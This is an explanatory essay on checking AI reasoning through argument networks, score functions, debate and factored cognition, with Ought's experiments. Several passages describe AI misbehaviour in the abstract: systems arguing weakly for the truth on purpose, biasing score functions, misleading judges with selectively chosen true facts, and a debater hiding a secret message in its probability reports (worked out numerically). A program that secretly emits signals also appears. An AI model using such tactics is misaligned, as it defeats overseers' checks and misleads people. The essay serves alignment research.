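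To cover more numbers, people decide to accept Fermat's test as well, which 8051 failed. A number N passes if dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Every prime except 2 passes, but so do some numbers that aren't prime, such as 341, 561 and 645. An AI system can now argue that 341 is prime because it passes the test, or that it isn't prime because it is 11 times 31, and both arguments get a high score.

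| How the score function treats a number | Reach (out of 999) | Numbers with high-scoring arguments on both sides | Numbers with a high-scoring false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts two factors as showing it isn't prime | 831 | 0 | 0 |
| Also accepts Fermat's test as showing it is prime | 998 | 3 | 3 |
| Accepts two factors, or a list of divisions showing that it has no divisor from 2 up to its square root | 999 | 0 | 0 |
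| Accepts any argument that an odd number is prime or that an even number isn't | 999 | 0 | 333 |

Going back to factors alone removes the three contradictions but gives up 167 primes. Barstad expects such trade-offs in general, and thinks wiggle room may be low only in fields with precise terms, such as mathematics and computer science. The list of divisions avoids the trade-off here, so a better form of argument can sometimes improve reach without adding wiggle room.

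Barstad compares vague terms to wood in a skyscraper, which is fine in places but can't hold up the whole building. A network might use precise terms in every step but the last, which would go from a precise statement about a program's behaviour to the vaguer claim that people would trust its output. The precise part could be very long without shifts in meaning making it less reliable.

A score function can have more or less wiggle room. The function is worse if an AI system can reach a contradiction in 10 steps that reviewers accept than if the shortest such route takes 10,000. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* suggests using the length of the shortest route to tell whether a new rule has helped.

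An opposing system that extends a finished network succeeds if the high-scoring nodes it adds contradict any claim already in the network, not only the main conclusion.

One reader objected that there are often good arguments on both sides, and that an AI system should be able to argue both for and against a claim. Barstad replied that an argument that shifts someone's view a little is different from a demonstration that a conclusion follows. A network can still express mixed evidence through its claims. For example, it can include "some evidence favours the drug" and "some evidence counts against the drug", which are both true and don't contradict each other. But a score function that rewards both "the drug works" and "the drug doesn't work" doesn't help someone decide whether to take it, because those claims contradict each other.

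### Consistent and wrong

The last score function in the table treats all odd numbers as prime. It has no wiggle room and complete reach, but it is wrong about 333 numbers, including 9 and 15. Low wiggle room is necessary for a score function to be trustworthy, but this example shows that it isn't sufficient.

Barstad gives three reasons why wiggle room might be low. The score function may be good at picking out the judgements that people get right, which is what Barstad wants. It may be intelligent enough to work out an answer itself and reward networks that agree with that answer. Or someone may have built in a bias towards certain answers, as with the odd numbers. A score function that works out its own answers might be right, but people would still have to trust an AI system's reasoning, which is the original problem.

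Errors that every reviewer shares can also be consistent, but some lead to contradictions. For example, many people once believed that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the belief were true, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because together they are heavier. Barstad's test could find a contradiction like this without a physical experiment.

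Other shared errors are consistent with one another. In the 1970s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and thought that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. If those doctors had been the reviewers, a network supporting the stress explanation could have scored high, while one supporting the bacterial explanation would have failed because the doctors rejected its assumptions. The test would have found no contradiction, although a bacterium causes many ulcers. Reviewers who were hard to fool wouldn't have helped either, because a doctor can hold a false view consistently.

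Language models that judge arguments show a similar gap. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a small model by showing it pairs of arguments in both orders. On 6,433 pairs, the model chose the same argument in both orders, before and after further training, but its choice matched the preference of human judges only about 82% of the time.

Barstad therefore also wants to compare the conclusions with facts. AI systems would try to build high-scoring networks for predictions that people can check easily and safely, such as what a program will output or how an experiment will turn out. A false prediction with a high score counts against the score function even if no network contradicts it. A trial of antibiotics would have exposed the doctors' mistake. People can't use this check on claims that are dangerous to test, such as how an AI system would behave if nobody could switch it off.

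### Trying equally hard on both sides

The contradiction test works only if the AI system argues equally hard for both sides. A system could mislead people by building an excellent network for a false claim and a deliberately poor one for the truth. People would then see one high score and one low score, as they would if the false claim were true.

The design assumes that the systems try to maximise their score on every request. Barstad lists this as a prerequisite and doesn't know how hard it would be to achieve. Rewarding a rival system for finding contradictions would help, but not if both systems hold back on the same questions.

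Sincere effort may not be enough either, because the true side can be harder to argue. The number 2^(2^20) + 1, which has 315,653 digits, passes Fermat's test, so the second score function in the table, applied to larger numbers, would reward the claim that it is prime. Jeff Young and Duncan Buell proved in 1988 that it isn't prime, but without finding a factor. The score function accepts only factors, so an AI system that can't find any has no way to argue for the truth. A failed search for contradictions therefore shows only that these systems couldn't find one.

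### Letting AI systems propose the score function

Barstad describes the parts of a score function but doesn't give a complete one, and expects people to need help writing it. AI systems may know better than people do which arguments fool people. *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* compares getting their help to having magicians set rules for other magicians, such as a ban on cards. Barstad's other examples include using only one hand and allowing slow-motion cameras. Countless tricks rely on far fewer techniques, so a few good rules could prevent most of them.

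The system that builds networks has no incentive to propose such rules, because it scores higher if reviewers are easy to fool. A separate system would write score functions and get points for low wiggle room and wide reach. If it could write them without restrictions, it could get those points by deciding the answers in advance. For example, its score function could check whether reviewers would answer yes to "Is it concluded here that P≠NP?" and subtract points if they would. Networks for P = NP would then always win, and no contradiction would appear.

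Barstad would limit what the system can propose in several ways.

- **Questions.** The score function may ask reviewers only a small number of questions. They come from a list that people have approved, or have to look at least as general and unsuspicious as the questions on that list.
- **Length.** The program must be short, which leaves no room for a long list of favoured answers or for much reasoning. Predictions of people's answers come from outside programs and don't count towards the length.
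- **Building blocks.** The system has to assemble the program from parts that people have supplied. At its strictest, this means that it can only choose a few settings.
- **Information.** The part that scores a node doesn't see the rest of the network, and the part that scores the network doesn't see what the nodes are about.

The limit on length is meant to favour general rules, which remove more contradictions per line of code. A rule against ambiguous terms may remove contradictions on thousands of questions, while a line that favours one answer removes very few. Barstad compares a biased score function to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, which is usually harder to make than a bowl that never leaks.

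But some biases are simple. "Odd numbers are prime" is shorter than any correct test for primes, so a limit on length would favour it. Hiding the subject prevents this bias, because the score function can't depend on whether a number is odd if it isn't given the number. Hiding it doesn't prevent a rule that looks neutral but hurts one side. For example, a ban on statistical arguments would have removed most of the early case that smoking causes lung cancer, but left those who denied it with other kinds of argument.

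To check whether the limits are good enough, Barstad applies the contradiction test to the score functions themselves. AI systems look for two score functions that both meet the limits and have low wiggle room but reward opposite conclusions. In the table, the score function that uses a list of divisions and the one that calls odd numbers prime have no contradictions of their own, but they disagree about 9. Limits that allow both are too loose, and people can learn this without knowing which score function is wrong.

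### Wentworth's objection

In an online discussion with Barstad, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that any of this would work if people lacked the expertise to judge the steps, or didn't realise that they lacked it. He thought an AI system might well have learned rules for when people's judgement is reliable, but asked how people could get it to state those rules, or tell whether it had stated them accurately. He also didn't see why people's limits on the system would help if they didn't really understand what they were doing, and pointed out that a score function can avoid contradictions without rewarding truth.

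Barstad agreed with the last point and added that people don't have to judge the rules by reading them, because the rules are score functions, which people can test. They can look for contradictory networks, for approved score functions that disagree, and for high-scoring predictions that turn out to be false. If the limits work as intended, making them stricter should make the score functions agree more, even on questions that nobody can test directly. If the limits don't work, the disagreements should remain, and people will know not to rely on the method.

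These tests work well against rules whose errors show up somewhere. They would expose an AI system that had invented a rule about which reviewers are reliable, if that rule also let through contradictions or false predictions. Barstad argues that a rule would have to be very peculiar to pass all the tests and still fail on the one question that matters.

The reply is weaker against mistakes that the reviewers share. Every score function relies on predictions about the same people, so a stricter one may only reflect their shared belief more accurately. Score functions that relied on doctors in the 1970s might have agreed more and more closely that stress causes ulcers. Agreement between score functions is good evidence only if shared human error is unlikely or experiments would reveal it, so Wentworth's objection still applies to questions where neither is true. Barstad doesn't claim that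 the method is sure to work, and recommends exploring it alongside others.

### Misleading people with true statements

A network can mislead people even if everything in it is true and reviewers make no mistakes. *JANUS* (2026), which tests language models for distortion that uses only true statements, draws on decades of research on people. Speakers can create a false impression by choosing which facts to emphasise, and two equivalent descriptions of the same choice can lead to different decisions. The order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them. According to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), true evidence can also be used to manipulate the beliefs of AI systems.

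In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) apply this to checking AI systems. They imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can prove the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points towards poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe something the debate was never meant to test.

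Their theorems, published in September 2026, concern the narrower problem of how much hidden information a debater can pass on while still answering accurately and winning. In the debate protocol they study, one system works through a long computation and reports the probability of each next result. A random draw based on that probability then determines the result. An opponent can challenge a report that is too far off, but must allow small differences because both systems only estimate the probabilities.

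A debater can use that allowance to send a message. Suppose the true probability is 50% in each of 10,000 rounds, and the debater reports 51% if its secret is "yes" and 49% if it is "no". The expected number of positive results is then 5,100 for "yes" and 4,900 for "no". Someone who knows the code and checks whether the count is above 5,000 will learn the secret about 98% of the time.

The theorem that guarantees almost no effect on the verdict requires much smaller shifts, below 1/2,400, so the same message would take at least 5.8 million rounds. But debates with more rounds give away more information, up to the size of the secret.

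As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the opponent challenge the average error over many recent rounds. Averaging exposes a steady shift because random errors tend to cancel out. With this check, a debater that always shifts its reports by a detectable amount wins at most one in 150 debates, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Averaging over more rounds catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more work. The check also wouldn't stop the debater from passing on information in other ways, such as by choosing which true facts to mention about the bridge.

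If every node in an argument network is true, the main conclusion is true. But people may also come to believe things that the network contains no argument for. The contradiction test can't detect this, because true statements never contradict each other. An AI system could build one network from the missed repairs and another from faults in the steel. Both would show that the bridge is unsafe, and both would deserve a high score.

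Barstad suggests keeping the nodes hidden, which protects people from much of this because they can't draw the wrong lesson from evidence they never see. When they need to know what caused the damage, they can make that a separate claim and ask for networks arguing for and against it. Barstad also suggests having opposing systems look for questions that quote several nodes at once, to show reviewers where a term that seems harmless in one node causes a problem in another. Similar questions might expose a slanted choice of facts.

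The main conclusion can mislead too. Suppose 20 studies found that a drug works and 40 equally good ones found that it doesn't. One network could list only the 20, with the conclusion "Going only by these studies, the drug probably works." Another could list only the 40, with the opposite conclusion and the same qualifier. Every node in both networks can be true, and the conclusions don't contradict each other because they are about different evidence. To make the score function useful to a patient, its author would have to require conclusions based on all the relevant studies. Each conclusion would then depend on the assumption that the network's list is complete, which a reviewer can't judge from the listed studies.

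## Arguments that are hard to cut into separate steps

Every method so far needs an argument already divided into steps that a person can judge. Some good arguments may not divide that way. A short step can rely on ideas that take months to learn, and evidence can be convincing only when considered all together. Experts can be right without being able to explain why. An AI system's quick reasoning may become impossibly long when the system writes it out for people.

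### Short steps that need long training

Robert Moses never held elected office, but he drafted New York State laws that gave him enormous power. Robert Caro's biography of him, *The Power Broker*, describes how legislators passed these laws without knowing how much power they were giving him. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the story to show that a few key phrases can be enough to hide how much power a law gives away. A reviewer could read a node containing one such phrase in seconds, but would need to know a lot of law to see its effect. Other reviewers might approve the node without realising they had missed anything.

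In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by the AI safety institute MIRI, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises amplification. This is Paul Christiano's plan to combine many copies of a limited but trustworthy assistant into a more capable group, train a new assistant to imitate the group, and repeat. Yudkowsky imagines assistants who each work for one day, knowing only arithmetic in the morning and understanding algebra by the evening. He asks how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

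Hessian-free optimization relies on second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope changes. A network with a million adjustable numbers has a trillion second derivatives, so the method never writes them all out. One step in an explanation might be "the Hessian times v is the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction v". That step is only one line, but someone who knows only algebra can't judge it and won't learn enough calculus in a day. Acceleration gives people a rough idea of a second derivative, but Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it.

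The assistants could still do the work by following rules they don't understand. Yudkowsky calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. If the room orders a meal, the person inside can't choose the dish. Yudkowsky argues that the assistants' good intentions similarly can't guide a plan that none of them understands. Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system of trustworthy parts is trustworthy, but hopes to combine the assistants without creating harmful goals. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

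Checking a step is easier for the assistants than inventing one. If the rules are sound and somebody understands the final statement, a person can confirm a step by following the rules without understanding them, as programs did for the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weak against steps that follow fixed rules.

For other steps, the author can try to confine the difficult ideas to a few nodes. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, gives an example from linear algebra, a proof that no linear operator T on a seven-dimensional space makes T² + T + I nilpotent. An operator maps vectors to vectors, and I is the operator that leaves them unchanged. A nilpotent operator turns every vector into zero when applied enough times. The table gives a slightly shortened version of Harth's proof.

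| Step | What its reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| T multiplies some nonzero vector v by a number λ. | A theorem to look up |
| So T² + T + I multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1. | How operators combine |
| λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ | School algebra |
| (λ + ½)² + ¾ is positive. | School algebra |
| So repeating T² + T + I never turns v into zero. | Little more than school algebra |
| So T² + T + I is not nilpotent. | The meaning of "nilpotent" |

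Only the second and last steps need much explanation of the subject, but their reviewers still have to know it or learn it in the time available. Barstad's score function can be based on the judgments of people who already have the training, since it doesn't have to reflect what the average person thinks. This answers the objection for established fields, but not for ideas that an AI system has invented itself, because nobody has spent months learning them. The system can define each new idea in terms of older ones, but a reviewer may then have to work through a long chain of definitions to understand one step.

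### Many weak clues

In *Informal Inference* (1870), the theologian John Henry Newman argued that people become certain of particular facts by accumulating many independent probabilities. These are "too fine to avail separately", and too subtle and numerous to turn into formal arguments. Newman said this reasoning differs from a formal argument as a portrait with all its details, shades and colours differs from a sketch.

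Suppose historians want to know whether Anna or Ben wrote an unsigned letter. They find 20 small clues, such as an odd spelling, each of which is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a letter by Anna as in one by Ben. If Anna and Ben were equally likely authors at first, one clue raises the probability that Anna wrote the letter from 50% to 60%. A reviewer asked whether that clue shows that Anna wrote the letter should say no. If the network had a node like this for each clue, reviewers would reject all 20. But if the clues are independent for each possible author, together they raise the odds that Anna wrote the letter to 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1.

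The author can fix the argument by limiting each node to a claim about how strong one clue is, then multiplying the strengths together in a final step. The result then depends on whether the strengths are right and whether the clues are independent.

| Evidence | Probability that Anna wrote the letter |
|---|---|
| 20 independent clues, each 1.5 times as likely if she did | 99.97% |
| Only 15 of these clues | 99.8% |
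| 20 independent clues, each 1.2 times as likely | 97.5% |
| 20 clues at 1.5, in four groups of five that always occur together | 84% |

Losing five clues hardly matters, so this is the kind of robust argument that suits random checks. Overestimating the strength of every clue matters more. If the true strength is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the chance that Ben wrote the letter is more than 80 times as high as estimated. If the estimate overlooks the groups, the true chance is more than 500 times as high. Few people could tell a strength of 1.5 from 1.2 by intuition, and a reviewer who sees one clue can't know which others belong to the same group.

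Statisticians can deal with this when all the evidence is of the same kind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a plan for finding out whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher searches for studies, drops those with clear flaws, and keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. A standard statistical model combines the results, and a further analysis looks for reasons why they differ. People can judge the quality of each study separately, and a formula weights each result.

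Newman's objection still holds for evidence of different kinds. A detective's evidence may include a nervous answer, a train ticket and a motive, with no agreed formula for weighing one against another. Someone then has to judge all the evidence at once, in a single large node.

### Judgements that nobody can explain

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells how the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and the number of that house. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, that he had asked himself which one, and that the answer had then come to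 his mind.

HCH is Christiano's idealised model of a group of people thinking together. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he describes a person who can consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had such a machine too. This is an endless version of Ought's tree of helpers. According to the post about Ramanujan, reasoning in explicit, verbal steps probably could not reproduce his intuition, but it is enough to check his results. Mathematicians have proved nearly all of the roughly 3,900 results he compiled.

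In Ramanujan's puzzle, the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204. Anyone can check this answer without knowing how Ramanujan found it, by adding the numbers from 1 to 203 and then those from 205 to 288. Both totals are 20,706.

Unexplained judgement is a bigger problem when there is no separate way to check the result. A doctor may recognise a dangerous mole at a glance without being able to explain how. A network can then use the doctor's record in place of reasons. Its premises might be that the doctor called this mole dangerous, that biopsies confirmed 95 of the doctor's last 100 such calls, and that this mole is a typical case. Reviewers can judge all three, although they may need another doctor's help with the last.

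AI systems depend on this kind of judgement too. A system that learned to translate from millions of sentences may have no better reason for choosing a word than its training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way to test a system that claims an ability whose workings nobody can follow. An opponent creates a similar problem with a known answer and gives it to a fresh copy of the system. For example, if the system claims it can tell whether a huge number has a factor in a certain range, the opponent can multiply two secret primes and ask the copy about the product.

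The copy might detect that the problem is artificial and respond that it doesn't know the answer. For some problems, it isn't feasible to make up examples with known answers. A good record is also weak evidence for questions very unlike those it covers. So the objection still applies to judgements with neither a separate proof nor a relevant record.

### Dividing the thinking and dividing the checking

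John Wentworth, who also doubted Barstad's score functions, argues against factored cognition in general, which he calls "problem factorization". He describes his argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and says his considered views are usually kinder. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and debate "the Extremely Long Jury Trial". In his view, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing up mental work. He adds that good intentions don't solve this, because most real bureaucrats are already trying to help.

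One of Wentworth's examples is a contract that a business owner and a lawyer write together. The owner knows what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually produce a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and he thinks they still have no good general solution. He also cites Ought's disappointing experiments in which people took turns working on a programming problem.

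An engineer who shared his doubts explained why such work is hard to divide. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm. A team can miss that solution if one person knows only about the laser and another only about the algorithm.

Others replied that copies of one AI system would have the same goals, unlike the employees of a company, and that developers could work out an elaborate procedure once for every copy to use. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but thought that proposals should then make it central and test it. He found the point about shared goals less convincing, because he had worked at startups of about 20 people where nearly everyone wanted the same thing and coordination was still difficult. He also feared that helpers in a huge tree would pass on the catchiest messages, whether or not they were true.

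Most of this criticism is about dividing the work of producing something, such as a contract or a solution. An argument network divides only the checking. Harth's account of thinking suggests that this should be easier, because people already understand things by breaking them into parts. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head may split the problem into 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 and solve each in one step. They also choose each new question based on the answers they already have.

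In Harth's simple model, each question increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage. If the increase is 10%, ten questions multiply it by 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by almost 14,000. Someone with time for only a few questions falls far behind someone who can ask many, and their helpers can pass on only what they manage to put in writing. Harth therefore doubted that HCH could solve the hardest problems. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people who didn't know a subject, and had at most 30 minutes each, solving the hardest exercise in a textbook on it.

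He was more optimistic about debate, because an AI system that already understands the answer can choose how to divide the argument. He thinks following an argument takes only a limited set of skills. The same reasoning applies to networks and is a good answer to Wentworth's examples of joint work, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about unexplained judgement. According to Harth, the smallest steps in our thinking are like intuitions, which we can't inspect. If an intuition takes thousands of examples to learn, a reviewer who lacks it won't gain it from a page of explanation.

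Wentworth also denies that checking is usually easy for people who couldn't do the work themselves. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. His uncle could see that, but he couldn't tell which developers were competent, and may not have known how much better the app could have been. Others replied that people can easily test many things they would find hard to make. For example, anyone can tell whether a phone makes calls, even though few people could design one.

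Whether reviewing an argument takes less skill than inventing one depends on what needs checking. A customer can see that an app is slow, but not that it leaks data. A network could correctly show that the app stores every address without anyone asking who else can read them. Reviewing takes less skill only after someone has worked out what the network should prove.

### When the readable version is too long

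There is a general reason to think people could follow any AI system's reasoning given enough time. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, and according to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the original number. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this power could be enormous. If it were 100, two steps by an AI system could become 2^100 steps for people, or about 10^30. The post's hypothetical example is an AI system that has learned a shortcut from its training data, while a version of its reasoning that people could judge would be about as long as the data.

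The power of 100 is hypothetical, but much smaller powers can also make an explanation too long for a person to review. Suppose an AI system reasons in 1,000 steps and needs 1,000 simpler steps to explain each one. The full explanation has a million steps. With four levels instead of two, it has a trillion, and a reviewer who spent three minutes on each step would need more than five million years.

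Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only one disputed step at each level, which takes 4,000 steps in the example with four levels. But it is vulnerable to the hidden flaws that Barnes and Christiano found, and the 2024 version that avoids them needs the full argument again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that an AI system that writes code would then have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

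An argument network has the same problem. Programs that predict reviewers' answers save people from reading a trillion nodes, but the AI system still has to write every node and the programs still have to evaluate each one.

Barstad replies that the network doesn't have to follow the reasoning the AI system used to find the answer. There are often many ways to argue for a conclusion, and only one of them needs to divide into manageable steps. For example, an AI system might discover that 8051 isn't prime by a method that is unexplained or a trillion steps long, and then argue for this by stating that 83 × 97 = 8051. Reviewers would only need to check the multiplication.

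This reply works only if a suitable argument exists and the AI system can find it. Wentworth doubts that these conditions will hold often enough in AI safety. He agrees that some problems divide well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about the real world. But a plan to make AI safe contains many smaller problems, and a single one that people can't divide could make the whole plan fail.

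### Arguing that a program is reliable

A network can also argue that a program is reliable and then use the program's output. To establish Pythagoras's theorem, for example, it doesn't have to explain any proof of the theorem. Barstad suggests that the AI system could write a program that proves theorems and build a network to show that the program works. The rest of the argument is short:

1. If the program reports that it has proved a statement, the statement is true.
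2. The program reports that it has proved Pythagoras's theorem.
3. So Pythagoras's theorem is true.

The first premise may need a large network, but the same network can support every later result from the program. The argument also doesn't have to grow with the length of the calculation, because a short program can run for a trillion steps. This is the best answer to the objection about length, at least for calculations that an understandable program can carry out. Barstad expects many networks to use this technique. Reviewing all the nodes about a piece of code might take a person far longer than writing the code, but Barstad thinks this is acceptable because people would review few or none of them.

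Showing that a program does its job may not be enough to show that it is safe to run. In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky describes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to show that it does nothing else. It might also change the computer's memory in a way that sends out mobile phone signals. An argument network could show that the program solves the cube without revealing that it also sends these signals.

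Christiano would have a more capable AI system oversee the weaker one that writes the program, with access to information about how the weaker system thinks. He would also look for situations in which the weaker system is especially likely to do harm, or for proof that it won't. He said both problems were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them.

The technique also works less well when the program is a large neural network. People may understand the code that runs it, but its answers depend on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can explain what each one contributes. An author who uses its judgements as premises has to rely mainly on its record, as with the doctor, and that record covers only questions whose answers people could check.

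## Experiments with people who each see one part

Experiments can help show whether people can judge an argument without seeing all of it, but researchers have run few. Ought published the most direct test in January 2020. The arguments in it were about film reviews and had only about four steps each. But half led to false conclusions, each judge was meant to see only one step, and Ought applied the weakest-link rule.

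### Claim trees about film reviews

In each trial, an expert (an Ought employee) read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert argued for the claim with a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step using only more quotations.

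The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought also tested two simpler versions of every argument, one with the claim alone and one in which quotations supported the claim directly. For 49 arguments, 24 with true conclusions and 25 with false ones, Ought collected at least four judgements on every step. The full versions had 207 steps, and judges gave 2,722 judgements across all three versions.

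People often disagreed about the same step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their answers. The rule had two settings, a percentile and a threshold. For example, with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, a step passes if about three-quarters of its judges think the claim is more likely true than false. Ought chose the settings separately for each version, after seeing the answers. It looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

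| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that are true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

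The arguments helped. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median answer of 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims.

But the numbers are small, and rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The precision of 0.91 means that 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true, so one more false acceptance would have reduced it to 0.83. With subclaims, people accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one, and Ought says its results don't show whether this difference is real. Confirming a difference between 65% and 69% would normally take about 2,000 claims for each version.

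The best settings for the full version nearly gave every judge a veto, because a step failed if any judge's answer was below about 23%. Other settings gave much worse results.

| A step passes if | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| its lowest answer is above about 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| its lowest answer is above about 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
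| about three-quarters of its answers are above 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| half of its answers are above 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |

Moving from the first row to the third lets through two more true claims and seven more false ones. Ought picked the first row's settings to suit these 49 arguments, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

One problem was that judges tended to agree with what they read. On most steps their average answer was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. This is especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because a false argument passes unless judges object to at least one step. Ought could compensate by following the most sceptical judge on each step, but that judge is sometimes wrong, and 14 of the 24 true claims failed.

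### What the judges got wrong

Ought studied the mistakes that occur when about three-quarters of answers have to be above 50%. It counted nine false acceptances, one more than its summary figures imply. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that important evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

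1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The judges thought the main claim followed from the subclaims, but none of the subclaims gives the reason for the reviewer's excitement, which was the film's artistic treatment of history and not its politics. A careful judge could have noticed this gap without reading the review. The second expert couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no line in the review mentions what the subclaims leave out. Ought suggests letting rebutters make claims of their own.

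In other cases, the quotations meant something different out of context. One false claim, that a film features a group of high-school activists, was supported by the quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". "Kids" and "brats" could describe teenagers, but the reviewer was using them for immature people in their twenties, one of whom has graduated from college. According to Ought, a claim supported by quotations like these seems more than 60% likely to someone who sees only the quotations and less than 10% likely to someone who has read the review.

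A judge who sees only the quotations and answers "60%" has made no mistake. As with Tweety the penguin, information elsewhere makes the step's conclusion wrong. The second expert could have supplied that information, but had only about 200 characters, and the clues to the activists' ages were scattered through a review that could be 5,000 characters long. A judge who insisted on strict validity would have rejected the step, since people can be "kids" without being at school, but that standard would also reject most claims about a film review.

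Twelve true claims failed at the same settings. Ought's example of how this can happen is a review that suggests a film is good without saying so. One paragraph describes what a woman called Ruth has to put up with, including a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck that spews smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but a judge who sees only two or three lines of it has little reason to think that the reviewer liked the film.

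This is Newman's problem of many weak clues, and Ought expects larger trees to help. Better authors would also help, because in eight of the twelve cases the experts made mistakes in choosing the claim, the subclaims or the quotations.

The design may also have favoured the method. The same expert wrote each claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited the full version. Some judges worked on several steps of one argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had affected them.

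The biggest gap is that nobody judged a whole argument at once. The experiment shows that people who see single steps can do better than guessing, but not whether they do better or worse than people who read all four steps together.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

The relay experiments that Wentworth cites against dividing up mental work tested something different. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. One problem was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and any notes and code from earlier players, add something useful, and hand over to someone new. The organisers thought one of these programmers working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four.

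This poor result is hard to interpret, because 48 hours is only about 290 turns, or seven per problem, and the organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. Players made progress most easily when the previous person had left a clear next task, such as writing a fast test for primes, which a player could do without understanding the rest of the problem. In other turns, a player spent all ten minutes reading a long document about what others had tried.

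Most of the difficulty was in deciding what to do next, which someone reviewing a finished step never has to do. The relay therefore tested whether people can produce work in small pieces, but not whether they can review it that way.

One of the failures is relevant to reviewing. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code remained at the end. The program was too large and complex for anyone to find the mistake easily in ten minutes. If that line had been its own node, with an explanation of what it was supposed to do, a reviewer could have spent all ten minutes on it.

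### Missing branches

Ought's judges often erred because something was missing from the page, and psychologists had found a similar weakness decades earlier. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of possible causes is incomplete (*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, 2012, first published in 1978). They used a fault tree, a diagram of the things that could go wrong with a system, to show why a car might not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

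Students who saw the whole tree put about 39 cases under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, and 8 under "all other problems". Another group, who saw a tree without those three branches, should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there and divided the rest among the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" was still only about half what it should have been.

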